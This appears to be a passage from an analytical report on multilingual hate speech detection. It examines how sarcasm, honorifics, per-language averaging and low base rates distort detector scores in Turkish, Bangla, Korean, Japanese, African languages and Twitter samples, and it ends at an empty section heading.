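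The share of hate is far lower still on an ordinary platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages, including Turkish. At that share, GPT-4.1's rates on the literal entries would give a precision of about 1%. Its false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary tweets than on entries about sensitive topics, but precision on a test set that is half hateful is a poor guide to precision on a real platform.

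### How 5% of sarcasm disappears into the average

BERTurk trained on SU-HS caught 78.7% of the literal hate and 37.2% of the sarcastic hate. Suppose that 5% of the hateful posts on a platform are sarcastic and that the detector has the same recall there. Its overall recall would be

0.95 × 0.787 + 0.05 × 0.372 = 0.766

This is only 2.1 percentage points lower than the detector's recall on literal hate, even though the detector misses nearly two thirds of the sarcastic hate. Its false positive rate doesn't reveal these misses either, since it is about the same for literal and sarcastic posts.

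The effect on macro F1 is even smaller. On 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, the detector's macro F1 would be about 0.704, compared with 0.710 if it caught sarcastic hate as often as literal hate. Differences between training runs could easily hide this gap. The detector's recall on the held-out SU-HS posts had a standard deviation of 0.058 across its five runs, nearly three times the drop in recall caused by sarcasm. If 20% of the hate were sarcastic, overall recall would fall to 0.704, which a team might notice.

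GPT-4.1's false positives on sarcastic posts would be just as hard to see. If 5% of harmless posts were sarcastic, its overall false positive rate would rise only from 25.8% to 27.3%.

Macro F1 does not distinguish the two detectors well, even on the forum entries, where sarcasm is common. Over all 479 entries, it is about 0.76 for GPT-4.1 and 0.74 for BERTurk trained on SU-HS. However, BERTurk missed about 59 of the 94 sarcastic attacks, while GPT-4.1 flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries as hateful.

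The 5% share is hypothetical, but a Persian collection suggests it is not unrealistically low. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022 and classed 31% as hateful, under a definition that also covers hostility towards political and occupational groups. Implicit hate made up 7% of the hateful tweets, and 36% of the implicit hate used sarcasm or figurative language, which is about 2.5% of all hateful tweets. Some of the explicit hate may also have been sarcastic.

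The Persian results also show that an overall score can reveal little about a small subset of the data. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on tweets from all ten years had a macro F1 of 79.0 on held-out tweets, but its recall on implicit hate was 3.7%. So few hateful tweets were implicit that missing all of them could lower overall recall by no more than seven percentage points. In one tweet the model missed, the writer asked clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", a threat of hanging phrased as a polite choice.

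Llama 3 is a generative language model, not an encoder, so these misses probably have more to do with training on labelled posts than with the type of model. The evidence on sarcasm alone is limited, however, because the held-out fifth of the collection would contain only about 43 implicit hateful tweets, roughly 16 of them sarcastic or figurative. The model did even worse on historical and cultural references than on sarcasm, with F1 scores of 2 and 4 out of 100, respectively.

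### Mock praise and emojis in Bangla

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar gap between open and indirect hate in Bangla. The researchers trained six detectors on about 120,000 posts from existing collections and tested them on about 200 posts they had labelled themselves, of which 70 were explicitly hateful, 60 implicitly hateful and 70 not hateful. The best detector used BanglaBERT, an encoder pre-trained on Bangla text. According to the abstract, its F1 was 91.4% on benchmark data, 75.3% on the new posts and 63.4% on implicit hate that involved sarcasm and emojis.

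The results tables describe these figures differently, giving 91.4% as the accuracy on the merged collection and 75.3% as a "combined accuracy" on the new posts. BanglaBERT's F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on the three benchmarks tested separately, so its performance varied about as much between benchmarks as between the merged collection and the new posts. The combined figure may not include false alarms, since for all six detectors it is within one percentage point of the plain average of the results on explicit and implicit hate.

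Comparing explicit and implicit hate within the new posts is more informative. BanglaBERT scored 88.2% on explicit hate and 63.4% on implicit hate. Its score on explicit hate is close to its accuracy on the merged collection, which suggests that indirect wording caused more trouble than the change of data. All six detectors scored more than 24 points lower on implicit hate. But the study did not label the harmless posts for sarcasm, so it can't be used to calculate the false positive rate on sarcasm, as the Turkish design can.

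Some of the "missed" posts might not count as hate under other definitions. BanglaBERT gave a hate score of only 0.08 to an ironic "Great! Waiting to see more!" and 0.13 to "Nowadays everyone is a leader!" Neither comment names a protected group, so a detector that followed HateCheck's definition would be right not to flag them. A BiLSTM detector using FastText word embeddings gave 0.22 to a comment that said not to waste bullets on "them" because one dog would be enough. The contempt in that comment is much plainer, although the reader still has to know who "they" are.

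BanglaBERT also wrongly flagged political sarcasm as hate. It gave a score of 0.76 to a comment mocking someone as a "peddler of liberation war values". Tisha and colleagues regard the comment as political commentary, not hate, and warn that such errors could suppress satire and criticism of politicians. Fine-tuned encoders can therefore make the same kind of error as GPT-4.1, even if they make it less often in the Turkish test.

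Emojis are often the only visible sign that a Bangla comment is sarcastic. "You're such a great patriot!" reads as praise, but a laughing emoji turns it into ridicule. Some of the examples in Tisha and colleagues' study repeat the same sentence with different emojis. One sentence blames "people like you" for ruining the country. The model flagged it when the emoji made it sound like an accusation, but not when the emoji made it sound like a joke. Tisha and colleagues consider the joking version hate disguised as humour.

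BanglaBERT's F1 on the test posts was 0.63 when every emoji was deleted and 0.75 when each emoji was replaced with Bangla words for the emotion it usually expresses. Emojis appeared in 48% of the posts, so deleting them must have changed the model's decisions on a substantial share of those posts.

The gain probably comes from keeping information that is lost when emojis are deleted, but it does not show that the model can recognize sarcasm. A fixed translation gives a laughing face the same words in a friendly joke and in a jeer. The experiment also did not test text with the original emojis left in place, so it cannot show whether translating them is better than leaving them alone. Teams using a similar detector could start by checking whether their text-cleaning step removes emojis.

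With so few posts, the results are only a rough guide. A score of 63.4% on 60 posts corresponds to about 38 correct decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 75%. The set also includes 15 synthetic posts, which the researchers made by rewording others to add examples of implicit hate. Like template cases, these posts are not independent evidence, and they make up a quarter of the implicit group if all 15 are in it.

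### Newer models and different instructions

The 55% false positive rate on harmless sarcasm comes from a single prompt used with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model several generations behind the leading models of December 2026. Current models may do much better, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on Turkish or Bangla posts labelled for both hate and sarcasm.

The Persian study partly updates these findings because it includes GPT-5. Without labelled examples, GPT-5 had a macro F1 of 68.0, lower than the fine-tuned Llama 3's. It also flagged harmless figurative language more often, such as a joke that the Iran nuclear deal was so great that "we're still searching for its results". GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error on Turkish political jokes.

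Bokaei and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5 detects more implicit hate than Llama 3, because implicit hate made up about 22% of the hate GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for Llama 3. But GPT-5's share could be lower simply because it missed more explicit hate. Each model's recall on implicit hate would show which one detects more of it, but the study reports this only for the fine-tuned models.

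Instructed models can also flag too few comments. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali comments, with instructions to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. In a sample of 500 comments, human annotators marked 46 as hateful, while the models marked between 9 and 26, with an average of 14. These counts do not show whether the models and the humans chose the same comments.

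The models differed even more on sarcasm. The human annotators marked 35 of the 500 comments as sarcastic, while Claude marked 33 and Gemini only two. In a larger sample that all four models labelled, they agreed that most comments were not sarcastic, but they never all marked the same comment as sarcastic. High agreement between models can thus come from a shared tendency to answer "No".

Pramanik and colleagues attribute the low counts to the instruction about uncertainty. In the Turkish study, the prompt told GPT-4.1 to choose the most likely label when unsure, which may partly explain why it flagged so much more. But the two studies also used different posts and models, and neither tested both instructions on the same posts. Running a current model on the Turkish entries with each instruction would isolate the effect of the instruction. If the cautious instruction lowered the false positive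 rate on harmless sarcasm while recall on sarcastic hate stayed about the same, the wording of the prompt would be a large part of the problem. If both fell, the model would still be unable to tell the two kinds of sarcasm apart.

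## Honorifics in Japanese, Korean and Bangla

Many of the sarcastic attacks the Turkish encoders missed were phrased as mock praise. Speakers of Japanese, Korean and Bangla can also mock people through grammar, because verb endings or pronouns in these languages mark how much respect the speaker shows. Changing a verb ending can turn an ordinary question into a sneer without adding a hostile word. Very few studies have measured how honorifics affect detectors. The most direct is a 2023 test of a Japanese cyberbullying detector, but some of its published numbers are hard to believe.

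### Respect for the listener and for the person mentioned

In Japanese, friends use *suru* for "do" with each other. *Shimasu* shows politeness to the listener, whoever the sentence is about. *Nasaru* shows respect for the person who does the action, and speakers use the humble form *itasu* for their own actions. *J-UniMorph* (2024), a dataset of Japanese word forms, classes *shimasu*, *nasaru* and *itasu* as polite, respectful and humble, respectively.

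Korean also separates the two kinds of respect. The end of the verb shows the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six such speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. A separate marker, *-si*, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. Someone telling a close friend that Grandmother has arrived would use *-si* for the grandmother and a casual ending for the friend.

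Bangla has three words for "you". Speakers generally use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The wrong choice can sound rude even when the rest of the sentence is friendly.

### How a respectful form can signal contempt

The linguistics term paper *cokka-sey-yo* (Park, 2023) summarises a 2013 article by Lucien Brown on sarcastic honorifics in Korean television dramas. In one of Brown's examples, a speaker says "mind your own business" with respectful forms of both "mind" and "your". In another, a speaker calls a stranger "your ladyship" while challenging her remark about "living crudely".

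Park then separates the effects of the two kinds of honorific when the listener is also the person the sentence is about. The next table shows Park's reading of the question "Did you eat lunch?"

| Verb ending | Respectful form for "you eat" | Said to a friend | Said to an elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | No | Ordinary | Impolite |
| Polite | No | Treats the friend as a child | Impolite |
| Casual | Yes | Sarcastic | Warm but still respectful |
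| Polite | Yes | Sarcastic | Ordinary |

The sentence in the last row is polite when said to a grandmother and mocking when said to a friend. A detector that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two uses, however accurately it processes Korean. Park's readings are judgements about constructed sentences rather than survey results, so other Koreans may disagree with some of them.

Brown and Park also differ over what an honorific means by itself. According to Park, Brown holds that honorifics are not inherently deferential and become polite or impolite only in context. Park replies that honorifics must express respect by default, because leaving them out where people expect them causes offence. If Park is right, a detector that learns to associate honorifics with courtesy has learned a real pattern but will fail on the exceptions.

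Sarcastic honorifics can sometimes be recognized from the text alone. Park argues that nobody expects respect in a vulgar insult, so a respectful marker on one sounds sarcastic whoever the listener is. A detector could in principle learn this combination without any information about the speakers. Mock respect with no vulgar word is harder to detect, because the detector would need information about the relationship between speaker and listener.

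### Two errors to expect

Honorifics could mislead a detector in two directions, depending on which posts contained them in training. A simple classifier treats each feature of a post as separate evidence. It starts from the odds that the post is hateful and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature:

New odds = old odds × (share of hateful posts with the feature / share of harmless posts with it)

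Suppose that polite endings occur in 10% of the hateful training posts and 30% of the harmless ones, a ratio of one third. If a hostile post would score 0.70 in the plain style, its odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. A polite ending cuts the odds to a third of that, 0.78, which is a score of 0.44. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the polite version of a post it would otherwise flag.

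The opposite error can arise when an honorific stands beside a group's name. Suppose that people who attack a minority often use an honorific to mock it, so that this combination occurs in 3% of the hateful training posts and 1% of the harmless ones. The ratio is now three. A harmless post with a score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Adding a sincere honorific triples the odds to 1.29, which is a score of 0.56, and the detector flags the polite post as hateful.

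These numbers are invented. An encoder does not treat words as independent in this way, but it can still learn the same associations from the same posts. Which error is more common in practice depends on how often people use honorifics in hateful and harmless posts, which none of the studies below measured.

### A consistency test in Japanese

*Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze, 2023) tested the most downloaded Japanese cyberbullying detector on Hugging Face at the time. Shibata and colleagues released the detector in 2022 after fine-tuning it on harmful forum comments and tweets. The test used 987 Japanese tweets, about half of them toxic. Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech, since a toxic tweet need not attack a protected group.

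The researchers varied each tweet's politeness level and the word for its target, such as "he" or "she". They made the same changes to toxic and harmless tweets, and the changes did not affect the labels, so a consistent detector should have made the same decision on every version of a tweet. The next table compares the downloaded detector with one that the researchers trained.

| Version of the tweets | Downloaded detector, "he" | Downloaded detector, "she" | New detector, "he" | New detector, "she" |
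|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word, no politeness level | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Respectful verb form | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| All other politeness levels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.82–0.87 |

On the unaltered tweets, the downloaded detector had an F1 of only 0.40, compared with 0.82 for the new one. The downloaded detector's score rose with some changes to the tweets and fell with others. With the respectful form, its F1 was at least 0.81 for seven of the eight target words but stayed at 0.20 for "she".

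Steinborn and colleagues attribute the gap between "he" and "she" to training text that uses honorifics less often about women than about men. Their other experiments only partly support this explanation. They measured how strongly ten Japanese and ten Korean language models associate each politeness level with "he" and "she". The Korean models leaned most strongly towards "he" when a narrator used honorifics about a person. The Japanese models did not show this effect, although the detector they were trying to explain was Japanese.

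The new detector is a multilingual sentence encoder fine-tuned on eight tweets and 384 altered versions of them. Its F1 was the same for "he" and "she" at every politeness level. However, the altered tweets used in training were much like those in the test, so its steady scores may not carry over to posts that people originally wrote politely.

### Can an F1 of 0.99 reflect real detection?

An F1 of 0.99 on this test would mean about ten errors in 979 tweets (the original 987 minus the eight used for training). That is far better than the new detector's score, and it would come from a model that scored 0.40 on the same tweets before the change. The change was the same for toxic and harmless tweets, so it gave the detector no information about which were which.

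A uniform change can still improve F1 if it raises all the tweets' scores by a similar amount. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which helps a detector that flags too little. To reach 0.99 this way, though, the detector would already have to rank nearly every toxic tweet above nearly every harmless one, and the change would have to shift the scores so that the threshold fell between the two groups. This would have to happen for several target words, since two of the others scored 1.00.

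Heavy flagging does not explain the 0.99 either. A detector that flags every tweet in a balanced test has an F1 of 0.67 on the toxic class and a macro F1 of 0.33. The 0.69 for "he" without a politeness level is close to 0.67, so the detector may well have been flagging almost every tweet in that case. Raising its scores further would have kept its F1 near 0.67.

The scores of 0.20 are also odd. The study does not specify which F1 it used. If it was macro F1, a score of 0.20 on a balanced test would mean that the detector misclassified at least three quarters of the tweets, much worse than guessing. F1 on the toxic class is more plausible, and 0.20 would then mean that the detector caught between 11% and 22% of the toxic tweets. But the published results contain exactly 0.20 for all eight target words at all five other politeness levels, including the humble form, which was left out of the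 altered tweets according to the study.

One possible explanation is that the scores for the altered tweets were calculated on the toxic ones alone. Precision would then be perfect, so a model that flagged nearly every tweet would have an F1 of 0.99, and one that caught one toxic tweet in nine would have an F1 of 0.20. This is a guess, and it contradicts the study's description of the altered set, which included harmless tweets too. The counts of true and false positives and negatives behind each score would show whether it is correct.

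The 0.99 is therefore very weak evidence that the detector recognised abuse. There is better evidence that it was inconsistent, because two versions of the same tweets with the same labels can only get different scores if the detector made different decisions. The verb form and the word used for the target must have affected what it flagged. Without the counts, it is unclear whether this harmed people targeted by abuse it missed, people who wrote harmless tweets it flagged, or both.

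### Bangla pronouns and Korean context

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose the right form of address. Native speakers from Bangladesh wrote short scenes that specify details such as the participants' ages, the setting and the purpose of the conversation. In 590 of the scenes, the model had to choose between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*. In another 392, it chose between four kinship terms, titles or other forms of address.

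The 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, got between 46% (Llama 3 8B) and 81% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these choices right. Guessing would get about 35%, so Llama 3 8B was not far above chance. Most models were too polite much more often than too familiar, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often used *apni* where Bangladeshis would say *tumi* or *tui*. Errors were concentrated in informal scenes and in those where an older person speaks to a younger one. Sijan and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from formal Bangla.

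The models also seemed not to account for scenes that allow more than one form. Annotators accepted two pronouns in 157 of the 590 scenes. The researchers could see the probability of each answer for six models. In five of them, the median probability of the top choice was 1.00, whether the scene had one acceptable pronoun or two.

None of these tasks involved hate speech, and choosing a pronoun is different from interpreting someone else's choice. The results still give reason to suspect both kinds of error. A model that predicts *apni* nearly everywhere may miss the mockery in an *apni* between friends, and it may misclassify an affectionate *tui* as contempt. Testing this would require both hateful and harmless messages with each pronoun, since a detector may treat the pronoun itself as offensive, as with the Sinhala tweets.

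*KOCOH* (Park and Song, 2026) pairs 3,000 Korean comments from two online communities, Dcinside and FMkorea, with their context. It compares human readers with 11 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The humans did better than every model, and GPT-5 came closest to them. The humans' recall and specificity (the share of non-hateful comments correctly passed) were balanced, while the models generally had much higher specificity than recall. The models therefore mostly erred by missing hate, the opposite of what GPT-4.1 did with Turkish sarcasm.

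This is good evidence that models struggle with Korean hate that depends on context, as mock respect does, but not that honorifics cause the errors. Park and Song report two factors that affect performance: vocabulary related to Honam, a region in the south-west of the country, and whether the sentiment is positive or negative. The dataset could still be used to study honorifics by sorting its comments by speech style and the presence of *-si*, then comparing recall and false positive rates between the groups. However, if most people in these communities write casually to each other, there may be too few polite comments for a firm result.

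For other languages, Sijan and colleagues cite *The Mask of Civility*, a 2026 test of whether models understand mock politeness in Chinese, and a benchmark on Javanese honorifics. They describe both as work on understanding and using polite language, not on moderation. The 2023 Japanese study appears to be the only published work that measures a detector's scores at different honorific levels in Japanese, Korean or Bangla.

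### "Shaheed": removals driven by one respectful word

The clearest case of a respectful word leading to removals is the Arabic word "shaheed". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes it as an "honorific" for somebody who died unexpectedly or honourably. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but it is also a personal name, and people use it for the victims of wars, accidents and terrorist attacks. Many other languages have borrowed it.

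Meta keeps a confidential list of people and organisations that it considers dangerous. Until 2024, its policy was to remove any post that called someone on the list "shaheed", because it treated the word as praise. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and advises on its rules, examines the policy in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (March 2024). According to Meta, the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

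The policy applied regardless of what the rest of the post was about. It would remove a complaint about the state of a road named after a listed person if the name included "shaheed". It would also remove a human rights defender's post condemning the execution of a listed person. The policy did not cover posts in which relatives used the word for someone killed by a listed attacker, but the Oversight Board warned that moderators might wrongly remove those too.

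Some members of the Board opposed lifting the ban completely. Some of them pointed out that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify people who commit violence, and that this can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals to justify a change.

The available data is weak. Researchers working for the Board read more than 12,000 public posts that contained the word and were written after the October 2023 attacks on Israel, and found only two that supported Hamas. But Meta had left these posts up, and nearly all of them mentioned no listed person or organisation, so the policy did not apply to them. The posts show how people ordinarily use the word, but they cannot be used to estimate how many of Meta's removals were mistakes.

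In a July 2024 update to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, Meta committed to ending the ban. It would still remove posts that broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher after the change. Some of that rise may come from news events that led more people to use the word.

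This case concerned Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, not its policy on hate speech, and it produced no F1 score. The over-removal also came from a rule that people wrote, whereas a detector would have to learn such a rule from its training posts. If a detector learned to flag any post with an honorific beside certain names, the effect on users would be similar, and outsiders would find the error hard to detect. The Board asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its classifiers for this policy in a form comparable across languages. Meta replied that it did not expect to share results by language or region.

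### A test that crosses content with form

Minimal pairs could measure both expected errors. A team would write 100 hateful and 100 harmless sentences about protected groups, such as "Nobody should rent a flat to [group]" and "[Group] are opening a restaurant on my street". Each sentence would have a plain and an honorific version, giving four sets of 100 texts.

Politeness to the reader and respect for the group need separate tests, because the first may lower a post's score while the second raises it. In Korean, one set of pairs would change only the verb ending, and another would only add *-si* to show respect for the group. A Bangla set could use messages to a member of the group that differ only in the pronoun and matching verb forms.

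Each pair also needs a stated setting, such as a comment to strangers on a news site, in which both versions sound natural. Otherwise, the honorific may turn a harmless sentence into mockery, as in Park's question about lunch. Native speakers should label both versions without seeing them side by side. If they label one version hateful and the other harmless, the pair belongs in a separate test of mock respect, where the detector should also label the two versions differently.

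Invented results for two detectors show how to read the test. Each number is the share of texts that the detector flags.

| | Hateful, plain | Hateful, honorific | Harmless, plain | Harmless, honorific | Macro F1, plain | Macro F1, honorific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Detector Q | 80% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The two detectors have the same macro F1 on both versions, but honorifics affect them in opposite ways. Honorifics lower P's scores, so it misses more polite hate, and raise Q's, so it flags twice as many courteous posts. If a detector's recall fell and its false positive rate rose, honorifics would be making it harder to tell hateful from harmless content.

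The team should also count how many pairs change in each direction. Suppose P flags only the plain version in 22 hateful pairs and only the honorific version in two. If the form made no difference, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. This assumes the pairs are independent, so the sentences should not all come from a few templates with the same ending.

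Adding "he" and "she" versions of sentences about individuals would show whether the gap in the Japanese study also appears in current detectors. A team that retrains its detector on honorific examples should keep some endings and sentence patterns out of the training data and use those for the next test. Otherwise, a better score may mean only that the detector has learned the test's wording.

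## A random day of Twitter: averages over languages and test sets

A detector that covers many languages often gets one published score, which averages over languages as well as posts. Researchers also calculate most scores on posts they found by keyword search, which differ from ordinary traffic. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. Perspective's average precision was above 0.5 on academic English test sets, but 0.11 on a random sample of English tweets from one day in 2022.

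### Two ways to combine languages

A detector that scores 0.80 in nine languages and 0.40 in a tenth has an average of (9 × 0.80 + 0.40) / 10 = 0.76, the same as a detector that scores 0.76 in all ten. Publishing the lowest score beside the average would show the difference between the two.

Pooling puts the posts from all languages into one confusion matrix and calculates a single score from it, so each language counts in proportion to its number of posts. If the tenth language supplied 1% of them, the pooled score would stay close to 0.80. Averaging the per-language scores gives a small language equal weight, but a test set with 25 hateful posts then affects the result as much as one with 600.

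Pooling can also reward a detector for recognising which language a post is in. Suppose half the test posts in language X are hateful but only 5% of those in language Y are, and a detector flags everything in X and nothing in Y.

| | Language X | Language Y | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hateful posts | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Posts flagged | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Macro F1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

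The detector cannot tell hateful from harmless posts in either language. Its average over the two is 0.41, but its pooled score looks respectable.

Separate scores for each language can also hide different kinds of error, as XTC's did in Spanish and Italian. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a detection system whose Llama-based versions had similar F1 scores in English, French and Greek, but their precision was lower in Greek, where they flagged too many harmless texts.

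### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences on 90,437 tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. The hateful class covers attacks over politics as well as ethnicity, religion, gender and disability.

The best model was AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder fine-tuned on all 15 languages together. Its macro F1 averaged 78.16 out of 100, ranging from 63.31 for Algerian Arabic to 91.22 for Swahili. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have replaced, averaged about 71 with 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The next table shows results from a single run of each model.

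| | Share of tweets that are hateful | Encoder: macro F1 | Encoder: F1, hateful | GPT-4o: macro F1 | GPT-4o: F1, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 3.1% | 59.4 | 11.8 | 71.5 | 53.0 |
| isiZulu | 3.4% | 84.3 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 67.8 |
| Hausa | 5.2% | 78.1 | 72.8 | 59.4 | 40.8 |
| isiXhosa | 5.7% | 81.6 | 72.0 | 57.7 | 38.5 |
| Somali | 8.3% | 60.9 | 32.9 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Tigrinya | 58.0% | 74.5 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 |

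Anyone choosing one model for all 15 languages by its average score would pick the encoder, which in this run detected almost no hate in Yorùbá. Even its macro F1 for Yorùbá alone, 59.4, barely shows how badly it did on hate, because its F1 scores were 84.0 on abusive tweets and 82.4 on neutral ones.

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that Yorùbá had too few hateful training tweets. That cannot be the whole explanation, because isiZulu had about as few (147 in the entire collection, against 150 for Yorùbá). The variety of the hate may matter too, because a model may need more examples to learn several kinds of hate than to learn one. Ethnicity accounts for 95% of the target labels on hateful isiZulu tweets but only 41% in Yorùbá, where the rest cover politics, religion, gender and other targets.

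The Yorùbá result is also uncertain. The encoder's published average over five runs is 74.3 in Yorùbá, 15 points above the macro F1 in this run, so either the runs varied greatly or the two figures were calculated differently. The number of hateful test tweets is unclear too. The paper reports at least 100 tweets of every class in each test set, but that would put two thirds of the hateful Yorùbá tweets in a test set with only 17% of all the Yorùbá tweets. If hateful tweets were as common in the test set as in the whole Yorùbá collection, there would be about 25. GPT-4o's score would then mean that it caught 22 of them and wrongly labelled about 36 other tweets as hateful.

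The average can also rise while the score for one language falls. Training on all the languages together raised the encoder's average from 76.45 to 78.16. In the single run, F1 on hateful tweets rose by 10.8 points in isiZulu but fell by 7.6 in Hausa.

### Test sets built from keywords

The share of hate in these collections is a poor guide to how common hate is in each language. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so researchers usually search for likely ones. For *AfriHate*, native speakers and the followers of social media influencers supplied keywords, and the team added existing lists of hateful terms. The number of keywords for hate ranged from 20 in Twi to 264 in Kinyarwanda.

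Even this search found mostly neutral tweets in Hausa, because some words are insults in one region and harmless in another. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For several languages, the team therefore asked annotators to pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling. In Twi and Kinyarwanda, native speakers collected tweets by hand, partly from public figures who often post abuse. Only 4.6% of the resulting Twi tweets are neutral.

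A collection like this is useful for training, but testing on it gives distorted results. It contains many examples of slurs on the keyword list but few of other slurs. Its harmless posts often contain a listed word or come from a heated argument, so the false positive rate on them may differ from the rate on posts about everyday topics such as football. The choice of keywords and accounts also affects which groups appear as targets. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and advise against using models built on their data to remove posts automatically.

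Relabelling can change the share of hate even further. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, uses an English collection in which 32.4% of the tweets are hateful. It also uses the tweets that Davidson and colleagues sorted into hateful, offensive and neither. Hate speech makes up 5.8% of that second set, but merging it with offensive language produces a "hateful" class that contains 83.2% of the tweets.

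### How rarity lowers precision

If p is the share of posts that are hateful, then

Precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)]

Suppose that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and that it checks 10,000 posts.

| | Hate is 30% of posts | Hate is 1% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3,000 | 100 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 2,400 | 80 |
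| Harmless posts flagged | 140 | 198 |
| Precision | 94.5% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 97.8% |
| Macro F1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. On the academic-style test, about one in 18 of the posts it flags is not hate speech. When hate speech makes up 1% of posts, seven in ten flags are wrong, although accuracy is higher. To reach 80% precision in that case, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of its current rate.

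When a test set has very few hateful posts, a single decision can change F1 substantially. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o to find hateful posts among the most reposted ones on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. In a check on 133 posts, GPT-4o found only one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged a satirical post that mocked Islamophobic reasoning. Its F1 on the hateful class was 0.40, and finding one more hateful post would have raised it to 0.67. The researchers decided to keep manual inspection as a regular step.

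Rarity also affects estimates of how much hate circulates. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as annotators for social scientists. One model, Zephyr, correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, but these errors cancelled out. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of posts were hateful, it would estimate that about 24% were.

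### Sampling every tweet from one day

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured detectors on real traffic by sampling at random from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and took separate samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger follow-up by much of the same team, draws on the same day's 375 million tweets and retweets, with a random sample of 30,000 original tweets for each language and country.

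In the follow-up, three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. "Offensive" meant abuse or swearing that did not target a protected group. The lead author then reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (read like Krippendorff's alpha). The follow-up applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy, whereas *HateDay* also counted attacks over politics, so the two give different shares of hateful tweets.

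The team tested Perspective and up to five of the most downloaded open detectors in each language. They scored each detector by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when the tweets are ranked from highest score to lowest. The next table gives the follow-up's results for Perspective, which was the best of these detectors in all eight languages.

| | Hateful tweets, of 30,000 | Share of tweets that are hateful | Average precision |
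|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |

The average over the eight languages is 0.15, which is not representative of French or Turkish. Scores also differed between countries that share a language. The best detector scored 0.28 on English tweets from India, 0.10 on those from Kenya, 0.07 on those from the United States and 0.05 on those from Nigeria.

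Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic test sets greatly overestimate how well detectors work on real traffic, where performance is especially low in non-European languages. *HateDay* gives Perspective's average precision on academic English sets as 0.589 in one place and 0.529 in another, both about five times the 0.11 in the follow-up.

Part of that gap arises simply because hateful posts are rarer among the tweets. The follow-up describes average precision as robust to class imbalance, but a detector that ranked posts at random would score about the same as the share of hateful posts, roughly 0.3 on a test set with 30% hate and 0.002 on the English tweets. Perspective could therefore separate hateful from harmless posts equally well in both settings and still score far lower on the tweets. The drop still matters to moderators, because they have to read the false alarms whatever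 the cause.

Rarity cannot explain the gap between Turkish and French, however, because hate was about equally common in both. Poor labels are also an unlikely explanation, since the Turkish annotators agreed more often than annotators for any other language.

### Two causes of the gap

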